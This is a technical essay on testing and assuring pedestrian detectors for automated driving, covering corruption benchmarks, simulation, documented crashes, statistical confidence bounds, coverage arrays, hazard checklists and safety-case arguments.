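If networks with 80% accuracy on the ordinary set usually reach 70% on the new pictures, and one of them reaches 73%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

The natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected earlier to reproduce the original test set. Effective robustness on these photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to images altered by an attacker to fool the network. A few single corruptions, such as changed brightness, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did. But training on brightness changes did not make networks much more robust on the new collections of photographs.

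Those classifiers are now outdated, and new photographs of everyday objects are a different kind of change from fog on a road. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to driving. They tested networks that assign a category to every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes recorded in good weather. They added 15 artificial corruptions of medium strength to Cityscapes images and compared the networks' scores on these images with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog.

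| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average over ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones, but the separate results for fog and night do not support this. Visual resemblance also does not indicate how well an artificial corruption predicts performance under real conditions. Artificial snow predicted the scores well even though it looks quite different from real snow to a person, and artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

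Even the high correlations may be weak evidence about weather, because the researchers compared raw scores. If three networks score 60, 70 and 80 on clear images, and each loses 20 points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog, the two sets of fog scores correlate perfectly, but the developer could have got the same ranking from the clear images. Taori and colleagues used their curve to remove this effect of clear-image performance, but nobody can tell how much of the 0.76 would remain after the same correction. The scores also average over all categories of pixel, including road and sky, so they don't show whether the networks miss pedestrians.

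If a developer tests a runtime monitor with an image filter, the 0.35 for fog is a reason to record some real fog too. A few hundred real frames would be enough to check whether the monitor's sensitivity and false alarm rate are anywhere near those on the filtered images.

### From the simulator to the street

A simulator can place a child behind a van a thousand times and vary the light each time. It also records what is in each scene, so experimenters can search for weaknesses without labelling images by hand. However, a weakness found this way may be caused by the simulation and not occur with real images.

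*Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* offers a way to narrow down the cause of a weakness. The team trained a network on 7,394 images from the simulator CARLA and recorded how well it marked each of 24,424 pedestrians. CARLA draws its pedestrians from a set of ready-made figures, and the network did worse on some figures than on others. To find out whether the figure itself was responsible, the team took two groups of pedestrians with different figures and paired each pedestrian in one group with the pedestrian in the other that was most similar in distance, visibility, size and position in the image.

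Suppose the network scores 0.50 on figure A and 0.70 on figure B. If the gap shrinks to 0.02 when the two are compared at similar distances, figure A scored lower because it was usually further away. If the gap remains, something about the figure itself caused it. The team found that the figure itself was the cause in only some cases.

A weakness due to distance has a good chance of recurring on real streets, where pedestrians are also sometimes far away, but a weakness due to the texture of one computer-drawn coat may have no counterpart there. The pairing cannot show which weaknesses recur, because every image in the experiment came from the simulator.

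In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a master's thesis written with Volkswagen, Smajić (2022) trained six types of detector on synthetic street scenes from KI Absicherung and on real ones from CityPersons, a smaller dataset. Smajić then examined 21 factors that might make pedestrians hard to detect and found that 16 mattered. The strongest included how much of the person was hidden and how clearly the person's outline stood out. Lens flare and overall brightness were among the five that did not matter.

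The count of 16 is based on both data sets together, so it is not the share of synthetic weaknesses that recurred on real images. The comparison is also weak on occlusion, where it matters most. The real images had no occlusion labels, so Smajić estimated occlusion with a model developed for the purpose. On four synthetic examples where the truth was known, the model estimated that people were 12%, 86%, 50% and 43% hidden, when they were really 22%, 95%, 68% and 38% hidden. Errors of this size can obscure the relationship between occlusion and missed detections on the real images.

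A direct test would count how many weaknesses found in simulation recur in real images. The experimenters could take 20 slices that were weak in simulation and 20 that were not, collect real street images for all 40, and measure recall on each. If 12 of the weak slices and 3 of the others were also weak on the real images, simulation would be a useful but imperfect guide. Without the second group, the experimenters could not tell whether 12 out of 20 was more than they would find in slices picked at random.

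Pasting real objects into real photographs is a compromise between a filter and a full simulation. Fishyscapes, a benchmark that Blum, Sarlin and colleagues introduced in 2019, includes street scenes with pasted-in objects and photographs of real obstacles on the road. Several methods for spotting unfamiliar objects did much better on the pasted ones, and the methods ranked differently on the two sets. One possible reason is that pasting leaves traces, such as an unnatural edge, which a method can detect instead of the object.

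### Natural failures on record

None of these doubts apply to natural failures that were established independently of the measure. The best-documented weakness of pedestrian detectors, reported in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, is that they miss children more often than adults. The first version of that paper, from 2023, had a different title and also reported a gap of about 7.5 points against people with darker skin. The revised version still reports an age gap, of about 20 points, but its summary no longer lists skin tone among the main findings. A tester should therefore treat the age gap as a known failure and the skin-tone gap as a suspected one to check for each detector.

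Road-safety institutes document failures of complete cars. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, published night-time tests of emergency braking with a dummy in various outfits. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy in more than 80% of the runs and tended to do worse when it wore reflective clothing. A Subaru Forester avoided nearly every collision. In 2022 the institute had found that emergency braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall but made no measurable difference on unlit roads in the dark.

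These tests record whether the car braked. If it did not brake, the camera may have been dazzled, the detector may have missed the dummy, or the braking software may have discarded a correct detection as too uncertain. Usually only the manufacturer can tell which of these happened, and only the first two count as failures of perception.

The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why the distinction matters. An Uber test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the category changed, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It was not designed to account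 for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, and when it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for another second.

A test that counts any box around her as a hit would find no missed detections here, while a test that requires the category "pedestrian" would find one in every frame. Neither would detect that the system discarded its record of her movements and delayed braking. The crash is a good test case for a monitor that checks whether an object keeps its category from frame to frame, but a poor one for a measure of recall.

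More recent official cases are less complete. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Opening an investigation establishes the crashes and the conditions but not the cause. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 driverless cars after collisions with chains and gates, and reported that a later version had already corrected the problem. No pedestrians were involved, but unlike most other cases, this one has software versions from both before and after the fix.

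### Testing a measure on the version before the fix

With both the buggy and the fixed version, a tester can check whether the measure would have flagged the bug in time. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, did this for ordinary software at Google. They gathered 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had recently fixed, and generated mutants in the affected lines of both versions. They counted a bug as coupled if at least one mutant survived the buggy version's tests and was caught only by the test added with the fix. Mutation testing on the buggy version would have reported that mutant and so shown developers which test was missing.

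This was true of 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. The researchers inspected 50 of the others by hand. In 27 cases, a stronger or additional kind of mutant might have helped. In the other 23, no obvious kind of mutant would have helped, for example because the developers had correctly implemented the wrong specification.

The 70% figure is a sensitivity, and the study gives no matching false alarm rate. Surviving mutants are common at Google. In the wider data, the median code change had one when its review started, whether or not the change contained a serious bug. The researchers also generated every possible mutant for the 1,502 bugs, whereas developers normally see at most one per line and seven per file. They argue that this makes little difference because tests usually catch either all the mutants in a line or none of them.

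Suppose a manufacturer learned from an accident that its pedestrian detector missed road workers in reflective clothing at night, and corrected this in the next version. The tester retrieves both versions and confirms on fresh images that recall for such workers rose from, say, 30% to 80%. She also retrieves the test set as it was when the old version was released.

She then freezes the measure, so its settings, threshold and any list of attributes must date from before the accident. The analyst who applies it must not know what the failure was. The measure should flag the old version but not the new one, and a slice search must also identify the right group.

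If the old test set contained no road workers in reflective clothing, no slice search could have found the weakness, and adding such images afterwards would make the test easier than the original situation. The tester should then check whether an adequacy score would have shown that the set was incomplete. To test a runtime monitor, she would replay the recorded frames from before the accident, along with many hours of uneventful driving to measure false alarms.

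The new version is an imperfect control because retraining a network changes all its weights at once, whereas Just and colleagues could separate a bug fix from unrelated edits line by line. If the new version is better at everything, a measure may stop giving warnings for reasons unrelated to road workers. The tester can check for this with updates that improved the detector in general but left a known weakness in place. A measure that also stops giving warnings after those updates is responding to the detector's general quality.

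### What a handful of cases can show

A manufacturer might be able to assemble six such pairs. If the measure raises an alarm about five of the six old versions, its sensitivity is 83%, with a 95% interval from 36% to almost 100%. If it also raises an alarm about one of the six new versions, the interval for the false alarm rate runs from less than 1% to 64%. These intervals are wide enough to overlap, so even a result this good leaves both rates very uncertain. The planted trial with 20 detectors in each group gave much narrower intervals. This is a good reason to estimate the rates from planted failures and use natural failures to check whether the estimates are plausible.

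The causes of natural failures are also often uncertain. A manufacturer may add images of road workers, replace the camera and lower the confidence threshold in the same update. If recall then rises, the failure was still real, but no one knows which change fixed it or whether "reflective clothing" described it correctly.

Hindsight can invalidate a test on natural failures. Since the crash in Tempe, any careful developer will think of people pushing bicycles. A search tool with "pushing a bicycle" on its list may well find that weakness in an old detector, but this doesn't show how likely the tool is to find a failure that is not yet known. Only failures that became known after the measure was finished provide a fair test, which excludes most of the famous ones for any new measure.

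Failures that nobody noticed are missing from the sample altogether. Suppose a detector family has 100 weaknesses, of which the 20 most conspicuous have come to light. If a measure finds 80% of the conspicuous ones and 20% of the rest, the test on past fixes gives a sensitivity of about 80%, while the true figure is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. Better record-keeping cannot remove this bias, because a weakness that nobody has noticed has no fix and no entry in the records. (Estimating how many such failures remain is a separate problem.)

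A collection of natural failures also depends on the detector that produced it. Taori and colleagues observed this with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because one network got them wrong. Networks weaker than that one scored close to chance, while for stronger networks each extra percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Images that one detector missed are therefore hard mainly for that detector and weaker ones, and a newer detector may do well on them without being much safer.

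There is no widely known test of an assurance measure on a version of a pedestrian detector from before a known failure was fixed. A manufacturer may have run one without publishing it, but outside researchers rarely have access to the old versions, the old test sets or the records of what went wrong.

Researchers could start with the gap for children, which is natural, independently established and present in publicly available detectors. They would run several slice searches on the 32 combinations of detector and data set from *Bias Behind the Wheel*, without telling the analysts what to look for. Each search's sensitivity would be the share of the 30 combinations with a significant gap in which it reports children. These 30 cases would not be independent, because they come from only eight detectors. Just two combinations showed no significant gap, so the researchers would have to find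 or train more detectors without it before they could measure false alarms.

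## How are rare cases covered, and what does passing say about them?

Researchers could measure the age gap in pedestrian detectors because street images contain many children. A test set may not reveal that a detector fails on a kind of pedestrian as rare as one in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 pedestrians has a 37% chance of including none of that kind.

### No misses in 300 trials

Suppose testers record 300 encounters between a car and a pedestrian, and the detector reports the person in time to brake in every one. If the detector's true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The testers look for the miss rate at which a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

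(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

A higher rate would make the clean run even less likely, so the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. To find out how many clean trials they need for a given limit, they solve the equation for the number of trials:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

This gives 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

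One miss raises the number of trials needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473. Good detectors can also fail the test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a miss, so about one in four such detectors would fail.

The 95% describes how reliable the test is when a developer uses it once. If a developer tests 20 versions that all miss 1% of people, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

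The limit also applies only to the mix of pedestrians in the trials. If 1 in 10,000 pedestrians is of the rare kind, a detector that misses all of them and no one else would pass a test on 300 random pedestrians 97% of the time. To get a 1% limit for the rare kind, the testers need about 300 such people, and finding them by ordinary driving would take about 3 million pedestrians. They could search for such people or stage the encounters on a test track instead, but they can't add these trials to the random ones to calculate an overall miss rate.

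### Why 300 frames are not 300 trials

The nuScenes recordings have two annotated frames per second, so 300 frames can come from only eight of the 20-second scenes. A detector that finds a well-lit man in one frame will probably find him again half a second later, when he has hardly moved. In the extreme case, all frames of a scene give the same result, so the testers have only eight trials. Eight trials without a miss show only that the miss rate is below 31%.

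*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) counts each recorded sequence as one trial unless someone has shown that the frames are independent. This may still overstate the number of independent trials, because some nuScenes scenes come from the same drive, with the same car and weather.

### A target met in dry weather may not hold in rain

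Patel and Jung examined whether a lidar detector that meets a performance target under one condition still meets it under another. They trained four copies of a detector and merged the boxes they predicted around cars. A box counts as uncertain if the copies disagree about its position or have little confidence that it contains a car. The detector rejects boxes above an uncertainty threshold. It meets the target if, averaged over frames, no more than a set share of the accepted boxes are wrong, for example because they contain no car.

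The researchers chose the threshold on data from one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged to another, such as rain. They then calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes. If the whole interval lies above the limit, the target does not hold in the new condition. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive.

In rain, a threshold chosen to keep wrong boxes to at most 10% of accepted boxes let through too many. Their average share rose from 9% in clear weather to 17%. The table shows what changed before any boxes were rejected. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty value separates wrong boxes from correct ones.

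| Change of condition | Share of boxes that are wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 34% to 76% | 0.92 to 0.85 |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 19% to 51% | 0.73 to 0.66 |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 33% to 42% | 0.84 to 0.86 |

At long range, the uncertainty value was less useful for telling wrong boxes from correct ones. In rain it was as useful as before, but there were more wrong boxes, and they were spread differently over the frames. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have concluded that rain made no difference.

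These results come from counting frames as independent trials, and the 10% limit was exploratory. At 1%, the strictest limit for which the researchers could choose a threshold, no change of weather clearly broke the target. When they counted recorded sequences instead of frames, only 5 of 240 comparisons were conclusive, and the target held in all five. The test data contained at most 12 rainy sequences, and even 12 flawless ones would only show that the share of wrong boxes is below 22%. The study therefore gives a plausible example of a target that fails in rain, but its data can't establish that it does.

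At the 1% limit, even the thresholds that still met the target in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct boxes. A threshold that rejected every box would always meet the target, because a frame with no accepted boxes counts as having no wrong ones. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

### Simulating the rare kind more often

In a simulator, testers can make rare encounters common and correct for this afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each simulated encounter gets a weight w, its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation. The estimated miss rate over N encounters is

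(1/N) × Σ wᵢmᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if the detector missed the person in encounter i and 0 if not.

For example, suppose one in 10,000 pedestrians in traffic is of a rare kind, and testers simulate 2,000 encounters, half of them with that kind. Each rare encounter has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the detector misses 200 of the 1,000 rare pedestrians and none of the others, the estimated miss rate is 200 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00002, or one miss in 50,000 encounters. With random sampling, the testers would need about 10 million encounters to see 200 such misses.

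The estimate is less certain than it looks, because 1,000 ordinary encounters without a miss show only that the miss rate in such encounters is below 0.3%, which is 150 times the estimate. The method therefore works well only if the testers know from other evidence that nearly all misses involve the rare kind of pedestrian, and if they know how common that kind is in traffic. If it makes up one pedestrian in 2,000, the true miss rate is five times the estimate.

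If the simulation never produces a certain kind of encounter, the estimate doesn't account for it, however dangerous it is. The simulated people must also resemble real ones in the ways that matter to the detector. Willers and colleagues warn that images can look realistic to a person and still differ from real data enough to make the test meaningless.

### Covering combinations of conditions

So far, the testers knew which rare kind to look for. Often the rare case is an unusual combination of ordinary conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as night, rain and an open umbrella, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But there are only 45 ways to choose two of the ten conditions, and each two have four combinations of values (both present, both absent, or only one of them present), which makes 180 value pairs. Six tests can cover them all:

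| Test | Conditions present |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Night, rain, child, partly hidden, parked cars, umbrella |
| 3 | Night, rain, child, bend in the road, oncoming headlights, large bag |
| 4 | Night, partly hidden, parked cars, bend in the road, oncoming headlights, dark clothes |
| 5 | Rain, partly hidden, umbrella, bend in the road, large bag, dark clothes |
| 6 | Child, parked cars, umbrella, oncoming headlights, large bag, dark clothes |

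Each condition appears in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two conditions appear in the same three. There are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five. Any two of these groups overlap, so every pair of conditions occurs together in at least one test. Because the groups differ, each condition in a pair also occurs without the other, and test 1 covers the case where both are absent. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array.

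Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a failure that needs three at once. Suppose a detector misses people only when they are in dark clothes under an umbrella at night. Each pair of these conditions appears in at least one test (night and umbrella in test 2, night and dark clothes in test 4, umbrella and dark clothes in tests 5 and 6), but no test has all three, so the detector passes all six tests with 100% pair coverage. Of the 120 ways to choose three conditions, 30 never appear together in a test. Twelve well-chosen tests would cover every combination of three, but they could still miss a failure that needs four.

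Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned this idea into a score for test sets. For a chosen number k of conditions, k-projection coverage is

(combinations of k values that occur in the test set) / (combinations of k values that are possible),

counted over every choice of k conditions. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper prints 10,260 for the triples, which seems to be a slip.) Experts can rule out impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night, and give important values a higher weight. If "night" has a weight of 3 and "partly hidden" a weight of 2, the test set needs six images that combine them.

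Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, calculate the score for six photographs of a motorway near Munich. Their five conditions, which include weather, lane and road surface, give 72 full combinations and 57 pairs of values. The photographs cover 6 of the 72 combinations, or 8%, but 32 of the 57 pairs, or 56%. For the next photograph, the software suggests a right-hand bend on a dry road, taken from the inner lane on a cloudy night, which would add seven pairs.

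Without weights, one image is enough to cover a pair, and one success only shows that the miss rate is below 95%. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of the six pedestrian tests, the testers need 299 independent encounters per test, or 1,794 in total. For all six limits to hold together with 95% confidence, they need 477 per test.

### Checklists of visual hazards

A coverage score is calculated from a list of conditions, so missing fog tests won't lower the score unless someone has put fog on the list. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from the chemical industry to make such lists more complete. In a chemical plant, engineers combine each property of a component with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what would happen.

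For computer vision, the team traced the light from its source through the air to the objects, the camera and the software. They described these stages with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words. For example, "light intensity" with "more" suggests overexposure, and "transparency of the air" with "less" suggests fog. The work took a year and produced 947 entries from 884 combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. By 2023 the list had more than 1,000 entries (Zendel, 2023, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*).

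The team tested whether the hazards make images harder for six programs that calculate distances from the images of two cameras. Experts marked the image areas that contained a listed hazard, and the team compared the error rate in those areas with the rate in the whole image and in randomly placed boxes of the same size. The marked areas had 1.05 to 2.23 times the error rate of the whole image. The random boxes had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas can't explain the difference.

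On the KITTI road scenes, the results were erratic. Reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces had also disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the true distances, so the team could score only 37% of the pixels in the marked areas. Tests of pedestrian detectors could have a similar problem if annotators miss the same people in the dark as the detector does.

The experiment supports the choice of hazards but doesn't measure how many are missing from the list. It also has no comparison group of experts who looked for difficult areas without the list, so it can't show how much the list helped.

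In the follow-up paper *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) reduced the list to 117 hazards for the same two-camera task and looked for them in popular test sets. They found no examples of 50 hazards, including dried mud on one lens and a cloud of pollen or small leaves. They caution that one image per hazard is too few for statistics. *WildDash* describes a driving benchmark that records which hazards each test image contains and scores programs separately for each hazard.

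### Test data chosen to expose defects

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, combine such measures into a procedure for enlarging a test set. They borrow the idea from software testing, where engineers list typical defects, such as division by zero, and write tests that would reveal them. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a data measure, such as k-projection coverage, and state which type of defect it addresses.
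2. Calculate it for the test set, and collect new data if the result is below the target.
3. Run the component on the new data. If its performance drops, the data are useful.
4. If necessary, repeat the process with another measure.

Sahu and Carlan's first case was a network that recognises stop signs, tested on a German collection of traffic signs. None of the images showed snow, so they added artificial snow, and the share of missed signs rose from 3.33% to 32.6%. They also generated images to produce combinations of active and inactive units that had not occurred in the network before. The network missed 98.33% of the signs in these images.

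In the second case, a network marked railway tracks and other parts of a scene in images taken from trains and trams. The test set covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, yet it contained no fog, because fog was not among the labels. With artificial fog on all the test images, the score fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. (The score is the average IoU between the marked areas and the true ones.)

Sahu and Carlan conclude that the enlarged test sets uncover more defects. The number of added images is unlikely to explain the drops in score, because ordinary images from the same source would probably have left the scores about the same. However, they did not check this by adding an equally large set of randomly chosen images. A more informative control would be artificial changes chosen without the coverage score. Random noise, which they added as a separate check on sensor faults, reduced the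 rail network's score to below 5%, a much larger drop than fog caused. A drop therefore shows that the altered images are hard, but not that the coverage score is good at finding hard conditions.

The third step also makes a drop almost inevitable, because testers keep the data on which the component does badly. The 32.6% is not an estimate of how many stop signs a car would miss in winter, because the snow is artificial and the figure isn't weighted by how often it snows. The images that made the network miss 98.33% of the signs may not resemble anything a camera would record. Sahu and Carlan say that testers should check whether artificially created defects can occur in the ODD.

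A stronger test would use detectors with planted failures. A team could add 1,000 images chosen by the procedure to one copy of the test set and 1,000 random images to another, then count how many of the planted failures each copy reveals.

### Estimating what remains unfound

However carefully the team chooses its tests, some failures will remain. Error seeding uses planted failures to estimate how many. Suppose the team plants 20 failures, and its search finds 16 of them along with 8 natural ones. If natural failures are as easy to find as planted ones, the search has found 80% of both. The total number of natural failures is then

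8 × 20 / 16 = 10,

so about two remain.

With only 20 planted failures, the search's true success rate could be between 56% and 94%, which means between zero and six natural failures remain. The search found eight natural failures, and chance variation in that count widens the range of how many remain.

The assumption that planted and natural failures are equally easy to find matters more. If the search finds only 40% of natural failures, the 8 it found came from a total of 20, and 12 remain. Since planted failures in detectors are often more conspicuous, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. Planting many failures in one detector can also lower the success rate, since Plumb and colleagues' tools found a smaller share of blind spots in networks that had more of them.

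A second method needs no planted failures. The team collects misses from randomly chosen drives, sorts them by type and counts the types that occurred only once. According to the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next miss will be of a new type is roughly

(types seen exactly once) / (all misses collected).

If 200 misses include 12 types that occurred once, the chance is 12 / 200 = 6%, because a miss picked at random from the 200 has a type missing from the other 199 only if it is one of those 12.

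A small share of misses can include many types. Squaring the number of types seen once and dividing by double the number seen twice gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen types. If 12 types were seen once and four were seen twice, the rough minimum is 12² / (2 × 4) = 18.

Both figures depend on how the team defines a type. If it splits "umbrella" into "umbrella in rain" and "umbrella in sunshine", more types will occur only once and the estimates will rise. The team must also count each encounter once. If it counts frames instead, at two frames per second, a person the detector misses for ten seconds adds 20 misses of the same type. A type that occurred in only one encounter then no longer looks rare.

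The drives must be a random sample of traffic in the ODD, so the team can't use misses from a test set built to be difficult. The estimate also leaves out people the annotators overlooked. And it treats all types alike, whether the next new one is a distant person behind a fence or a child directly in front of the car.

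## What must a safety case argue before it relies on a measure?

Suppose a manufacturer has run a weakness search on a detector, counted the rare types of miss and estimated how many types it has not yet seen. An assessor cannot tell from any of these figures alone whether the detector is safe enough. The safety case has to supply the steps from the figures to that conclusion, and if one step is missing, the argument fails even when every figure is correct.

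### One claim about pedestrians

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, explain its parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. A strategy describes how engineers split it into smaller claims, and evidence supports the smallest ones. The diagram also lists assumptions, which the argument takes for granted, and context, which limits what the claim covers. A safety case for a pedestrian detector might contain this branch:

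| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within the ODD, there is no describable group of pedestrians that the detector misses markedly more often than others |
| Context | The ODD: city streets, up to 50 km/h, pedestrians 3 to 50 metres away |
| Assumption | The camera is clean and works as specified |
| Strategy | Argue about the test set first, then about the detector's results on it |
| First sub-claim | The test set contains enough pedestrians of every kind named in the ODD |
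| Evidence for it | A coverage score |
| Second sub-claim | The detector has no weak slice on the test set |
| Evidence for it | The report of a weakness search that found nothing |

The search report supports the second sub-claim only if the search would probably have found a weak slice, and nothing in the table shows that it would. Engineers address this gap in a confidence argument, attached to the link between a piece of evidence and the claim it supports.

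*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) identifies six places in a safety case that need a confidence argument: the assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD), the performance that the wider system requires of the learned component, the training process, the training data, the test data and the performance evidence. Assurance measures mostly concern the last two.

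### When a good score counts as evidence

Burton and colleagues state the condition as an implication. A score counts as evidence if reaching the target in the test implies that the detector reaches the required performance in use:

E(s) > measurement target ⇒ ρ(G) > required performance.

Here s is a set of sample inputs from the ODD, and E(s) is the measure's score on those inputs. G is the guarantee the detector must meet, such as reporting a pedestrian who is less than half hidden, and ρ(G) is the probability that it meets this guarantee across the whole ODD. Suppose the target is 98% recall on the test set and the requirement is 97% on the road. A measured recall of 98.5% is evidence that the detector meets the requirement only if a detector that finds fewer than 97% of pedestrians on the road could not have scored that high.

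(The printed formula requires only that some suitable sample set exists. Taken literally, this is too weak, because any set on which the detector falls short of the target makes the implication true. The implication has to hold for the set that the testers actually used.)

The safety case must therefore argue that four conditions hold. The sample must be able to reveal faults that would break the requirement, and it must represent the operational design domain (ODD). The measurement must demonstrably correlate with the required performance. The results must extrapolate to the whole ODD, even to failures whose causes nobody knows yet.

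Burton and colleagues applied the conditions to two common kinds of evidence, an ordinary test set and a robustness analysis. The robustness analysis searches for small changes to an image that alter the network's answer.

| Condition | Ordinary test set | Robustness analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Able to discover faults | Gives an overall result but can hide a systematic fault | Covers only the disturbances that the engineers defined |
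| Relevant measurement | Errors on realistic images indicate real weaknesses, if the camera and surroundings match those in use | The link with overall performance is unclear |
| Representative sample | Probably shares the biases of the training data and may lack rare cases | Thorough around each chosen image, but depends on the choice of images |
| Results extrapolate | Limited by the size and make-up of the set | No clear method |

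A test on known failures is directly relevant to the first two rows, because it shows whether the measure reveals a known fault and whether detectors with the fault score worse than detectors without it. It can also refute the implication. In the umbrella trial described earlier, the measure missed the planted gap in 3 of the 20 detectors that had it. Each of these three is a counterexample, since the measure passed a detector that falls short. The safety case can therefore claim only that a detector which passes is probably good enough, and it has to state the probability.

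The trial provides little evidence for the other two conditions. Developers need data about traffic to show that a sample is representative. Planted failures cannot test extrapolation to unknown causes, so the best available check is a natural failure discovered after the developers finished the measure.

### Masking the lower half of the body

In their case study, Burton and colleagues require a detector to find pedestrians who are partly hidden, for example by street furniture or a pram. They looked inside a network to see whether including partly hidden people in the test set would be enough to test this requirement.

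They trained SqueezeNet, a small network, on CityPersons. It computes many feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where a particular pattern occurs in the image. The team looked for maps that respond to the lower body. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower half of a person's box was higher than its average over the whole image. Then they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 test images from Munich and repeated the count.

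The ten listed maps were active in 80% to 85% of cases on the unaltered images, but in only 5% to 25% on the masked ones. The network had evidently learned features that depend on seeing people's legs. A count of hits and misses among partly hidden people would not have revealed this. If most of the partly hidden people in a test set stand behind parked vans, with one side of the body visible from head to foot, the detector might find nearly all of them and still miss people whose legs are hidden by a low wall. A test set that contains occluded pedestrians may therefore still fail the first condition.

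However, the experiment does not establish that the network has such a weakness. Burton and colleagues report the activity of the feature maps but no miss rate for the masked people, and the network still finds the woman in the masked picture they print. Part of the drop in activity was also to be expected, because they chose maps that respond to legs and then hid the legs. A second run with the upper half of the body covered would have shown whether these maps respond to missing legs or to any large mask.

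To turn this into a test on a known failure, the team would count how many masked people the network misses. If recall were much lower for them, the team would have a known failure and could check whether a given test set or weakness search reveals it.

### Writing out every step

A confidence argument written in everyday language can hide a missing step. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) translates a short argument of this kind into formulas and checks it with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a conclusion only if every step follows.

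A box that cuts off part of a pedestrian can have a higher IoU than a box that is too large, but a car that avoids every box could hit the pedestrian only in the first case. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the detector's box contains the whole labelled box. Detectors often fail to meet this condition, so the researchers add a post-processor that enlarges every box. To set the enlargement factors, they check how much each detected box in the training images would have to grow to contain its labelled box. In their example, the worst cases need 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height, so the post-processor applies both factors to every box.

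(A box 40 pixels wide and 100 high would become 76 by 120 pixels. Even if the original fitted perfectly, its IoU would drop to 4,000 / 9,120 = 0.44, and a tester with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would record a miss. A developer who adopts this countermeasure has to change the metric as well.)

The first version of the argument had two premises:

- The training data are a faithful approximation of the ODD.
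- In the training data, the enlarged box always covers the labelled box.

The proof that the enlarged box always covers the pedestrian in the ODD failed at first, even though the conclusion seems to follow. The team had to add the trivial premise that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C, and the premise that the label always contains the pedestrian. The premise about labels can easily be false, for instance if an annotator cuts off an outstretched arm.

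With all four premises, the proof succeeded. But a proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and this conclusion depends mostly on the first one. Formally, the first premise states that whatever holds for the detector's output on every training image also holds on every image in the ODD. Cheng and colleagues call this condition extremely strong. One reason to doubt it is that the detector learned from the training images, so its boxes probably fit them better than they fit new images. A factor of 1.9 could therefore be too small on the road.

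Stated formally, the second premise requires the enlarged boxes to cover every labelled pedestrian in the training data. If the detector misses even one pedestrian completely, there is no box to enlarge and the premise is false. The argument therefore applies to badly fitting boxes but not to missed detections.

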